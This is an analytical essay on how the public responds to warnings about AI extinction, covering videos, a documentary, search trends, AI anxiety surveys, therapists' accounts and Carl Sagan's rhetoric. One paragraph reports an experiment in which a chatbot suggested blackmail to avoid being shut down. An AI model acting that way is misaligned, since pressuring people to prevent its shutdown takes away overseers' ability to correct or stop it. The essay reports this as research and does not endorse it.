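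According to the charity's own figures, people had watched the video for about 1.4 million hours by the time it reached 8.9 million views. That is roughly nine and a half minutes per view, or 29 per cent of the video. Among people who clicked "like" or "dislike", 97 per cent chose "like". But there was only about one like for every 25 views, so the 97 per cent figure leaves out most of the audience.

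The team credited the story, the cinematic look, the emotional ending and repeated testing of titles and preview images. They also noted that a BBC World Service video about the same scenario had done unusually well, which suggests that the story would have drawn viewers whoever told it. One commenter under Chana and Aric's launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, had already read the scenario and wrote, "I didn't get as emotional then as when I watched this." This is one of the few direct reports of how any of these works made someone feel, but it comes from one person on a forum full of people interested in AI risk.

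Viewers who disliked the video mostly called it alarmist or too speculative, or said language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. A critic commenting on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two* objected that the video implied most experts shared the scenario's assumptions. He cited a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AI with general human-level abilities. A viewer who left thinking most experts agreed with the scenario would have been misled, though the survey doesn't refute the scenario itself, in which AI systems help to discover new approaches.

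We don't know what these viewers came to believe. The charity said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what anyone did. It estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website. The team also came to feel that its first two videos hadn't fully made the argument for existential risk. It made a later video, based on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, partly to fix this. So even someone who watched *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* to the end may have remembered the story without clearly understanding why an AI system would turn against people.

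*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* compares channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minute, per dollar spent". Donors can use this to see which channels get the most attention for the money. YouTube's data can show how long people watched, but not how likely they think extinction is.

*AI X-risk in the News* compares survey participants' estimates of the chance of extinction before and after they saw real news items from CNN, Fox News, *Time* and *The Economist*. The participants were shown the coverage rather than coming across it themselves. The average estimate rose a good deal after the CNN and Fox items, but the median moved much less, probably because a few people made very large jumps while most hardly changed their minds. A video could affect its viewers just as unevenly, and its view count would not show this.

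### Borrowed audiences

Some campaigners now pay to reach other people's audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that all the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, speaks of a "massive awareness gap with the public", which expresses the knowledge-gap model.

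However, a person can evidently know a warning well and think it worth passing on to millions of people without believing its conclusion. Hank Green, the SciShow presenter who worked with ControlAI, has interviewed one of the book's authors on his personal channel and enthusiastically recommended one of 80,000 Hours' videos. He has had more exposure to the argument than almost any of his viewers, yet he told the newspaper that, while he takes all the views seriously, he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

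Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told a gathering of creators about a video that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz found a detail deep in the research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video then got ten million views. This wasn't a controlled test, and YouTube might have started recommending the video for another reason. If the new title did make the difference, it did so by getting people to click. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that highly frightening messages persuade people about as well as moderately frightening ones, but a creator paid by the view still has a reason to choose the more frightening title.

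Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, practised his warnings about AI on strangers in bars, airports and taxis. Technical terms such as "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to them. When he said "I think we might all die", they wanted to hear more. This is weak evidence that people can engage with a message about extinction, because Ladish is describing conversations that went well, and the strangers' curiosity doesn't mean they were convinced.

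### The documentary

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. Common Sense Media's review for parents, *The AI Doc*, calls the film "alarming but thoughtful" and reports that the first people he interviews tell him a superintelligence would have no use for humans and that extinction is close. He also talks to people who expect great benefits from AI, to company leaders such as Dario Amodei, and to critics of the industry such as the researcher Emily Bender. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* places anxiety, "more so than technological rigor", at the heart of the film and describes it as made for mainstream viewers.

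Few people saw the film in cinemas. It took $646,020 at 786 cinemas in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in its first two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). If a ticket cost about $12, the two-week total represents roughly 106,000 tickets. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by the middle of April, more than fifty for every ticket. The film's full audience was larger because it came out for home viewing on 14 April, but a great many people must have seen only the two-minute trailer.

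Most people who reviewed the documentary *The AI Doc* liked it. In June, Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* (2026) showed positive reviews from 89 per cent of 53 critics and favourable ratings from 87 per cent of the at least 100 ticket buyers who rated it. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, wrote that everyone needs to have this conversation more often. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* recommended it as an introduction for lay people but warned them about its sugary tone and cute animation. M.V. Moorhead enjoyed it but thought its attempt at a middle course ended in "a shrug".

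The reviewer Rodrigo Perez, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, thought the film would slightly calm people's fears while "also likely exacerbating your worst terrors". A viewer could be relieved that disaster is avoidable and still lie awake over the details, but Perez was guessing at other people's reactions. Kojder, reviewing the film for the site Flickering Myth, described his own. He wrote that the danger might lessen if enough people saw the film and demanded safeguards, but admitted that this took more optimism than he had. He concluded that perhaps the answer was to stop using AI altogether. In the terms of Witte's model, he accepted the threat, doubted that the collective remedy would happen, and turned to something he could do alone.

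Reviews and ratings show whether people enjoyed a film, but they are a poor guide to whether people believed it. Researchers have better evidence about other documentaries. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a study that found that *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film about climate change, increased viewers' knowledge and concern. Surveying people just before and after they watch *The AI Doc*, and again a month later, could test Perez's guess.

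### What people searched for

Online searches show what people look up without a pollster's prompting. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches for three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" had their clearest peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, then fell back. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. They rose slightly in August 2025, but this was apparently a side effect of a sharp rise in searches for "AI suicide" at the same time.

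Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news reports linked chatbots to the deaths of a man in Belgium (reported in April 2023), 14-year-old Sewell Setzer (October 2024) and 16-year-old Adam Raine (August 2025). Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the reports about Raine.

The timing only partly supports the view of Trippenbach and colleagues that such deaths move the public in a way that extinction does not. If a tragic story were enough to make people look up regulation, the first two deaths should have done so too. Raine's death led to a lawsuit, and news about a lawsuit gives readers a more obvious reason to wonder what the law requires of AI companies. The combination of a victim and a possible remedy may have prompted people to look up regulation.

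Google's charts show each phrase relative to the highest point on the chart, not the number of searches, so one enormous spike makes everything else look flat, and a line near zero can still represent a lot of people. Someone worried about superintelligence might also search for "AI 2027" or the name of a book instead of "AI extinction". The data are good evidence that the 2023 warnings didn't create lasting search interest in that phrase, but weaker evidence about how many people were interested, and they don't show what anyone believed.

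The series ends in the month *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, before the documentary and well before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the events of 2026 held people's attention for longer. Most Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos in September 2026 said they had followed news of the calls for a slowdown. Many people were therefore probably paying attention by then, though telling a pollster so takes less effort than looking something up.

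## Distress, resignation and indifference: individual responses

A poll average can be the same whether everyone is slightly uneasy or a few people can't sleep and the rest don't care. Psychologists have written questionnaires to score each person's "AI anxiety", which should help tell these situations apart. But most of what we know about the most upset people comes from therapists and reporters.

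### What AI anxiety scales measure

The most detailed questionnaire is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale by Wang and Wang. People rate their agreement with 21 statements from 1 to 7, so total scores range from 21 to 147. A typical statement is "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" (quoted in English in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*). Hajek, Zwar and colleagues gave a German version to 3,270 adults in January 2025 (*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, 2025).

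| Part of the scale | Statements | Example of what people are asked about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | 8 | Being afraid to read the instructions for an AI product |
| Job replacement | 6 | Being afraid that AI could replace jobs |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Being afraid that AI could get out of control and malfunction |
| AI configuration | 3 | Finding humanlike robots intimidating |

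None of the 21 statements mentions extinction. The closest are about AI getting out of control and robots becoming independent. Wang and Wang put both under "sociotechnical blindness", the failure to see how much AI depends on people. They therefore classed fear of losing control as a misunderstanding, though the researchers who warn of that danger would call it justified.

An AI engineer who lies awake worrying about human extinction might strongly agree with the four statements in that part of the scale and strongly disagree with all the others, for a score of 45. A pensioner who is terrified of learning to use AI and of humanlike robots, but nothing else, would score 87. The German mean was 69.6, so the engineer would count as below average in anxiety.

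A shorter questionnaire, the five-item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence scale, does include an item on whether AI will destroy humankind, but that item measures risk perception rather than fear.

Hajek and colleagues also point out that nobody has set a score on the longer scale above which AI anxiety counts as a clinical problem. The statements don't cover sleep, work or relationships, so even a very high score doesn't show that someone is struggling to cope.

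### Who is most affected

In Germany, women scored higher than men on average (73.6 against 65.5), and people with little education scored higher than those with a lot (76.9 against 65.5). The scores of these groups overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man only about 57 per cent of the time.

Retired people also scored high, at 75.0, though they have no job to lose. The eight statements about learning may explain this. In US polls about the speed of AI development or its growing use, young adults were more worried than older people. Boston 25 News reported that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who were more concerned than excited rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2026. Older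 people may be more afraid of using AI, while younger people may be more afraid of how it will affect their lives.

The German scores varied widely. About one person in ten scored 22 or less, which means strongly disagreeing with at least 20 of the 21 statements, and one in ten scored 112 or more. Some of the low scorers were presumably untroubled, but others may have been bored and chosen the first answer every time, which would give a score of 21. The whole survey took about 34 minutes. Only about one in nine of the people invited completed it, and Hajek and colleagues suspect that people who fear technology are less likely to join online panels.

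The 664 engineering students surveyed in *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) were also sharply divided over the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Their estimates were mostly either low or high, with hardly any near the average. The two groups differed in socioeconomic status, but not significantly in gender or department.

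In March 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) described a survey of 402 American adults by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. They had collected the answers in June 2023, so the survey can't contradict the polls of 2026. The title of their paper, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, uses AI researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe, but the survey measured agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most people disagreed, as would someone who put the chance of a takeover at one in ten but didn't worry about it.

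People who were lonelier or higher in neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions easily, were more negative about AI's effects. People who were agreeable, socially confident or familiar with technology were more positive. The wording of the statements may partly explain the result for neuroticism, because people who worry about most things are likely to agree with any statement that begins "I worry". Lonely people may have nobody to talk to about frightening news, an explanation Hajek and colleagues also give for high scores among widowed people. These associations do not show that pessimists are wrong about AI.

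Guingrich and Graziano recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Its users are probably more comfortable with technology than most Americans, and participants who were more comfortable with technology tended to view AI more favourably, so the sample may have been more optimistic than the American public.

In the German survey, people with higher AI anxiety had more symptoms of general anxiety (r = 0.34) and depression (r = 0.32). A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in one score account for about 12 per cent of the differences in the other. Hajek and colleagues cite a similar figure for climate anxiety (0.31), and much higher ones for fear of war (0.64) and anxiety about the coronavirus pandemic (0.76). Everyone answered only once, so the survey doesn't show whether the AI anxiety or the symptoms came first. AI anxiety could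 make people depressed, depression could make AI look worse, or losing a job could cause both.

### What therapists report

Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* reports an interview with Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who has practised for more than 17 years and says she has "never seen an existential threat like this". Her clients, mostly successful technology workers, worry about their careers and the future of humanity. The article also reports an interview with a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. She thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She compared it to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking her whatever else she was doing.

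Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are beyond her control. Jenny and Justin Matthews, two therapists who told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about AI, similarly recommend that people read less about it and focus on what they can control. In Witte's model, this advice controls the fear rather than the danger, though that may be exactly what someone with obsessive thoughts needs.

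Therapists hear more fears about jobs than about extinction. Harvey Lieberman, a clinical psychologist in New York, most often hears a fear of becoming useless, according to Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, which relays interviews by CNBC. One therapist in the article expected some clients to go back to school or change career, but because of lost work rather than the danger of extinction. Jacob Coxon did give up his job over that danger, but he is an AI researcher rather than a member of the general public.

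The word "existential" causes confusion here because therapists often use it for questions about meaning and identity. In Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), the psychiatrist Tracy Foose describes "a form of existential terror" that she felt when she discovered that companies could copy her face and voice. The psychologist Yuxin Sun, quoted in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, links existential dread to losing control and any sense of meaning.

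Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential fears about AI. About half said yes. This is hard to interpret, because some of those clients may have been afraid of extinction while others may have wondered what they were still good for.

Even if every one of them meant extinction, the answer would be weak evidence of how common the fear is. Suppose each therapist sees 30 clients and 2 per cent of clients ever mention it. About 45 per cent of therapists (1 − 0.98³⁰) would then have heard it at least once and would say yes.

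Journalists found these cases by looking for therapists who had something to say about AI, and people in therapy are more likely than others to be anxious already. Thompson's clients also work in the industry that the warnings are about. The evidence can look broader than it is, because Asharq Al-Awsat and The Week both draw on the same interviews, which The Week credits to the *New York Times*. The reports are good evidence that some people suffer badly over AI, and that fears about extinction can become mixed up with more ordinary ones. They can't show what share of the public is suffering, or whether The Week is right that the number of anxious clients will probably "rise exponentially".

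### Resignation, anger and calm

People who do nothing about AI can have different reasons. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who said he could do nothing to control AI, worries most about his job and pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. "It's going to evolve," he said. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico interviewed for the same Boston 25 News article, also thinks AI will keep advancing quickly under its own momentum, but she said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

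Theusch and Opp both expect AI to keep advancing, but only Theusch sounds resigned, so believing that a change is coming regardless doesn't determine how a person feels about it. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, describes a mood around AI that is closer to Theusch's. She compares it to depression over climate change, in which people sense that something is deeply wrong but think any action would be futile.

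Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, reacted with anger. She wants the government to protect children and privacy, and she complained of politicians, "You're all just sitting there". She also regularly uses AI to prepare her lessons, so a pollster who counted AI use as approval would misread her.

Researchers tested the End of World Beliefs Scale on 1,409 American adults. According to PsyPost, the questionnaire covers how soon people expect the world to end, whether they think humans or a divine force will cause it, how much influence they feel they have, and whether they think the end would be good or bad. A version about AI could help researchers distinguish people who feel powerless from those who think disaster is centuries away. The standard AI anxiety scale has no statement about whether a person could help prevent the harm.

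### An attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting fire to a gate but hurting nobody. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder and other crimes. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to the federal complaint, police found a document on him that opposed AI and discussed "our impending extinction" (KIOS, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

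The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) presented the suspect's guilt as fact and fear of extinction as his likely motive, though no court had established either. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had scheduled the preliminary hearing and that new details had emerged about the suspect's mental health.

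PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the attack. It said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years and had no other involvement with the group. It also warned that people with legitimate worries are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to be heard. That claim is plausible, but this case doesn't support it well, since PauseAI's petitions and protests were open to the suspect.

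If prosecutors are right about the document, the suspect believed that AI threatened humanity with extinction. Many people who have never attacked anyone believe this too, so the belief alone is almost useless for predicting violence.

### Fear and dread in climate research

Researchers studying distress about AI could borrow a question from climate research. In a 2021 survey, Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked young people whether their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. A similar question about AI would help to distinguish people who are worried from people who can't cope.

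In a British study, Sarah Gradidge of Anglia Ruskin University and her colleagues asked 418 people how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment, including fear, dread, anger and guilt. Participants also rated their support for climate policies such as higher taxes on airlines and fossil fuels. According to the university's press release, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), support was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread.

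No emotion predicted whether people believed in climate change. Most participants already did, with an average belief score of 339 out of 400. The paper suggests that dread leaves people feeling powerless, so they doubt that policies would work. This fits the theory that efficacy determines how people respond to fear.

Gradidge and colleagues advise campaigners to evoke "manageable levels of fear". Their study can't establish that this would work, because they asked participants how they felt in general, not how they felt about the climate. A participant might have been dreading a hospital appointment. Someone who can't pay the heating bill may feel dread and also oppose a fuel tax, without either causing the other.

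Chance is another possible explanation. Ten emotions and three outcomes (belief, willingness to act and support for policy) make 30 possible links, and at the usual threshold one or two of these would look significant by chance alone. Fear and dread are also so similar that most people who feel one will feel the other, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

The press release connects the result to an "inverted U", in which moderate fear motivates people and too much makes them give up. But comparing two emotions doesn't show what happens as one of them grows stronger, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear drop in persuasion for the most frightening messages.

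Support also depends on the policy. A tax on flights costs the people asked to support it, while safety standards for AI companies would seem to cost most respondents nothing, so someone full of dread might reject the tax but still endorse the standards in a survey. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read that an AI catastrophe is avoidable or almost inevitable, measuring their fear and dread of AI separately, and then asking what rules they would support.

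## Carl Sagan's popular science and its picture of humanity's future

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1934–1996) spent much of his career telling lay people that humanity might destroy itself, usually while showing them something beautiful. His career bears on whether a speaker can frighten an audience about extinction without leaving it hopeless, a question the British climate study of fear and dread left open. People who warn about AI still borrow from him. Dario Amodei, for example, opened his January 2026 essay with a scene from one of Sagan's stories.

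### How he worked

Sagan was a researcher before he was famous. Morrison, a former student of his who became a NASA scientist, credits him in the biographical essay *Carl Sagan* with the first computed model of the greenhouse effect on Venus. Sagan and a colleague also proposed that wind-blown dust causes the changing markings on Mars, which spacecraft later confirmed. He wrote for magazines from the 1960s, and from 1973 he appeared 26 times on *The Tonight Show*, the late-night programme he called "the biggest classroom in history".

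Sagan never learned to type and dictated his books, sometimes while walking on a beach. He typically used the same material in a lecture, then a magazine article, then a chapter. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Carl Sagan is Truly Irreplaceable* quotes a 1981 note in which he attributed his skill at explaining to having been slower than the most brilliant students. He could remember the steps because he'd had to work them out, he wrote, whereas the brilliant students "never see the mechanics of understanding".

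*Cosmos*, which Sagan created with the writer Ann Druyan, ran for 13 episodes on American public television in autumn 1980. In the series, he travelled through space in a "Ship of the Imagination" and back in time to the Library of Alexandria. He told a television critic that he wanted to "blow people's minds". Frequent close-ups of his face as he gazed into the distance showed viewers what they were meant to feel. According to Morrison, friends and critics agreed that these close-ups were the worst thing about the series, and a colleague cut most of them from a later version.

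### The last episode of *Cosmos*

The series ended on 21 December 1980 with *Who Speaks for Earth?* (Sagan, 1980), an episode about nuclear war. Sagan began with a story from Alaska in 1786, when the Tlingit people mistook a French ship for a raven god who would turn anyone who looked at him to stone. A nearly blind old warrior decided that his life was almost over, went out to look, and found a ship with men on it. Sagan contrasted this peaceful meeting with the Spanish destruction of the Aztecs, calling the first "choosing life" and the second "choosing death". Before he mentioned missiles, he had given his audience an example of a frightened person who looked at what he feared and learned something useful.

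Sagan then turned to the view from space, where national borders aren't visible, and to a dream. In the dream, he approaches an inhabited planet and its lights go out. He looks it up in a galactic encyclopedia, which gives it less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a century. Then the broadcasts from Earth stop too, and he finds the same figure in Earth's entry. He describes the loss in personal terms: "Never again a love or a child." Much later, a reviewer in Reactor's *Exploring Carl Sagan's Cosmos* found the dream "hideously serious" and the most sombre part of the series. That is one viewer's opinion, but it fits the script, which is clearly a fear appeal.

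Sagan gave no derivation for the 1 per cent figure and attributed it to an imaginary computer, so viewers could easily have mistaken a storytelling device for an astronomer's estimate. If the danger had been the same every year, a 1 per cent chance of surviving a century would mean a risk of about 4.5 per cent a year, and humanity would have had about a 12 per cent chance (0.01^0.46) of surviving the 46 years since the broadcast. Its survival is mild evidence that the figure was too pessimistic.

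His figures for the weapons were better supported, and he took care to make them imaginable. He started with the "blockbuster", a bomb with 20 tons of explosive that could destroy a city block. All the bombs dropped on cities in the Second World War came to about two million tons, or a hundred thousand blockbusters. By 1980 a single thermonuclear bomb could match that, and the world's arsenals held far more than 10,000 million tons. Sagan described this as a Second World War every second "for the length of a lazy afternoon". The arithmetic is right, since 10,000 million tons at two million tons a second would last 5,000 seconds, or nearly an hour and a half, and the real total was larger. Psychic numbing is the obvious obstacle to such a warning, and the comparison looks like an attempt to get round it.

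Sagan then tried to convince viewers that people could change course. He answered the objection that deep changes in society are impractical by pointing to some that had already happened. Slavery had lasted for thousands of years and was almost gone, women were gaining power that men had always denied them, and public revulsion had cut short some recent wars. In terms of the extended parallel process model, this is an argument for response efficacy. Sagan offered very little to build self-efficacy, because the episode didn't show viewers who wanted to prevent nuclear war where to start.

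After the section on nuclear weapons, Sagan took the audience in a few minutes from hydrogen to stars, heavier elements, cells, animals and people. He presented human beings as matter that had begun to wonder about its own origins. He then answered the question in the title with "We speak for Earth," and concluded that we owe our survival to the cosmos as well as to ourselves. It's hard to see how anyone could literally owe the cosmos anything, but as rhetoric the claim gives frightened viewers a reason to think that human survival matters a great deal, when the size of the universe might suggest the opposite.

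Roughly ten years later, Turner Home Entertainment released a new version of the series, with short updates by Sagan after the episodes. *Star Stuff*, a university case study of the *Cosmos* franchise, places this release around the end of the Cold War. Sagan was more cheerful in his update to the last episode, though he still counted some 50,000 nuclear weapons. He thought people had perhaps chosen life after all, because the Berlin Wall had fallen and governments had begun to reduce their arsenals.

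### The pale blue dot

In the early 1990s, Sagan and others persuaded NASA to have the Voyager 1 spacecraft photograph Earth from billions of miles away. The planet appeared as a speck in a streak of sunlight. Sagan's reflection on the photograph, in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*, is less than two pages long, and *Star Stuff* reprints it.

The passage starts by asking the reader to look at the dot again and recognise it as home. Sagan then lists many of the people who have lived there, including kings and peasants, couples in love, corrupt politicians and a "hopeful child". He describes them by type rather than number, and most readers will find someone they know among them. He then turns to the generals and emperors who shed so much blood to become "momentary masters of a fraction of a dot". He warns that nobody is coming from elsewhere "to save us from ourselves", and ends by saying that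 we have a duty to treat one another more kindly and look after the planet.

The television episode and the page of prose share most of their moves:

| Move | Last episode of *Cosmos* | Pale Blue Dot passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vast scale | A hundred billion galaxies and 15 billion years | Earth as a speck in a "great enveloping cosmic dark" |
| Shared smallness | No borders visible from space | Everyone who ever lived did so on the dot |
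| Danger of our own making | Nuclear war, in detail | Conquest and cruelty, with no weapon named |
| Responsibility | Loyalty to the species, and new institutions | Kindness, and care for the planet |
| Possible future | Survival, with exploration continuing | Other worlds: "Visit, yes. Settle, not yet." |

The episode presents cosmic scale both before and after the danger, so the audience sees nuclear war as part of something larger. The passage in the book barely mentions danger, referring only to our need to be saved from ourselves. That probably helps explain why people of very different politics can enjoy it, but it also means we can't learn much from it about how to deliver a warning. A reader may finish the passage feeling awe and goodwill without having formed any belief about how likely a catastrophe is or what would prevent one.

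A reasonable objection is that emphasizing Earth's smallness could just as well make people indifferent to what happens on it. Sagan's answer was that Earth is the only world known to have life. Experiments on awe could test whether audiences come to see Earth as precious, as he did, or only as tiny.

### Technological adolescence

Sagan's picture of the future came partly from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. His friend Frank Drake had devised an equation for estimating how many civilisations in our galaxy could communicate by radio. Most of its terms concern how often such civilisations arise. If we combine those terms into one rate, R, the equation becomes

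N = R × L

where N is the number of civilisations that exist at a given time and L is how long a typical one lasts.

As an illustration, if a new civilisation appeared in the galaxy every ten years and each lasted ten million years, there would be a million of them now. If each destroyed itself within a century of inventing radio, there would be about ten, probably too far apart ever to hear one another. In the early 1960s Sagan calculated that there were about a million, according to Smithsonian magazine. But no one had heard from any of them, and in the last episode of *Cosmos* he admitted that the silence made him wonder whether civilisations like ours rush into self-destruction.

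The silence is poor evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Life might hardly ever begin, intelligence might be rare, or other civilisations might not use radio, and in each case we'd hear nothing even if no civilisation ever destroyed itself. A signal would be far more informative. Civilisations that last longer can be detected for longer, so any we heard from would probably be long-lived, and its message would be evidence that someone had invented dangerous technology and survived it.

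This idea is behind the scene that Amodei borrowed from *Contact*, Sagan's 1985 novel, which was made into a film released the year after his death. In the film, a panel choosing a representative to meet the aliens asks an astronomer what single question she would put to them. She would ask how they survived "this technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. The metaphor implies that the danger is temporary, and that a species acquires power before judgement but becomes safer if it survives the time in between.

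Amodei opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with the question from Sagan's *Contact* of how a species survives its technological adolescence without destroying itself, and wishes humanity had the aliens' answer. He believes AI is about to put our species through the same test. To show why, he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people appearing in one country in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He then lists what should worry a national security adviser. The new country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use its citizens to kill people, or a dictator might use them to seize power. The country might also wreck labour markets elsewhere without meaning any harm, or change the world so fast that it causes other problems. Near the end, he returns to Sagan and imagines the same story on thousands of worlds. Each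 species survives industry and nuclear weapons, then faces its last test when it learns "to shape sand into machines that think".

(He attributes the idea of many worlds to *Contact*. There is a very similar passage in *Pale Blue Dot*, in which some civilisations set limits on what they may do and pass safely through a "time of perils", while others perish.)

Sagan's metaphor fits some of these dangers better than others. Terrorists and dictators are a problem of human immaturity, much as nuclear war was for Sagan. The metaphor fits a superintelligence with aims of its own less well, because even a wise, peaceful and united species could make a technical mistake when training one. Growing up would presumably make a species more careful, but that wouldn't be enough to prevent every such mistake.

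The metaphor also makes the danger sound unavoidable, because nobody can skip adolescence. Amodei calls the rite of passage "inevitable", and in January he thought that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", though by September he was asking for limits on its pace. Sagan used the same metaphor to argue against resignation, since he thought governments could simply have fewer bombs. Unlike Amodei, he had no commercial interest in the technology he warned about. When the head of an AI company describes his industry's products as a stage that humanity must go through, a suspicious reader may hear an excuse, even though Amodei also asks governments to regulate companies like his.

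The two men also differ in tone. Sagan's imaginary encyclopedia gave Earth less than a 1 per cent chance, while Amodei thinks "our odds are good". Amodei criticises people who discuss AI risk in language that reminds him of religion or science fiction, but he seems to accept some of it, since he starts with a science-fiction film and later writes that survival depends on "our spirit and our soul". He objects mostly to people who demand extreme measures without evidence to justify them.

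### What Sagan thought about intelligent machines

Sagan's published writing about AI in the 1970s was enthusiastic, so it offers little support to people who warn about the technology. Computers and People (1975) ran his article "In Praise of Robots" in May of that year.

In his 1979 essay collection *Broca's Brain*, Sagan devoted part of a chapter to the machines of the time. He was impressed by a program that could stack toy blocks and explain why it had moved them, and by chess computers, which he defended against people who sneered that humans could still win. He expected spacecraft to progress from the intelligence of an insect to that of a crocodile, then a squirrel and, in the "not very remote future", a dog. He also expected machines to mine the sea floor and collect rubbish. Society would have to find new work for the people they replaced, but he thought this "should not be too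 difficult" over a generation, because people enjoy learning.

Sagan reprinted a conversation between a depressed woman and an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the patient's statements into questions. He could imagine rows of booths, like telephone boxes, where people would talk to a tested computer therapist for a few dollars a session. The safeguard he named was confidentiality.

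People can feel threatened by a machine that does a job as well as a person. Sagan called this feeling one of our "primitive chauvinisms" and thought human survival depended on getting over it. He expected people to get used to intelligent machines as they had got used to pacemakers. The Sagan of 1979 would have considered much of the unease that pollsters now record a prejudice.

But he was writing about machines that ran a spacecraft or swept a floor, and his idea of a frightening future was one in which people had too few of them. He also chaired a study group that told NASA to use far more machine intelligence. Its members included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), the group estimated that computer performance had been doubling about once a year, or improving a thousandfold in a decade. The group also presented robots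 as a way to protect people from a dangerous technology. After that year's accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operating company had recruited short people to dash into radioactive areas, and the group argued that a robot should do such work.

In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan (1994) pictured human intellectual uniqueness as an island on which the tide was steadily rising. Computers already beat grandmasters at chess and wrote presentable short stories, and he asked, "What happens when smart machines are able to manufacture smarter machines?" This is the idea of recursive self-improvement, which now worries AI researchers. Sagan raised it in a passage about human vanity and did not describe it there as a danger.

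Sagan's views therefore don't clearly support either side of the current debate about AI. His general view that people gain power faster than wisdom supports caution about any technology as powerful as superintelligence. His specific remarks about machines support optimism, but he made most of them when computers were far less capable and one had only just qualified for the Minnesota State Chess Open.

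### A public that depends on what it doesn't understand

In his last years, Sagan warned about people more than machines. Journalists, including Hale (2025) in *Carl Sagan Made A Worrying Prediction About America's Future 30 Years Ago*, still return to a line from *The Demon-Haunted World*, his 1995 defence of science against superstition, in which he had "a foreboding of an America in my children's or grandchildren's time". In the passages Morrison quotes, Sagan argues that scientific ignorance had become more dangerous than ever, because citizens who didn't understand issues such as global warming or radioactive waste couldn't influence national policy or even make sensible decisions about their own lives. He returned to public ignorance of technology in his last television interview, in May 1996, where he also discussed Congress's decision to close its Office of Technology Assessment.

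Sagan had told a version of this story in the last episode of *Cosmos*. In his account, the scholars of Alexandria never explained their brilliant discoveries to the city's people, so nobody stopped the mob that came to burn the library. He presented this as history, but it works as a parable whose moral is that scientists who don't explain their work will lose everything.

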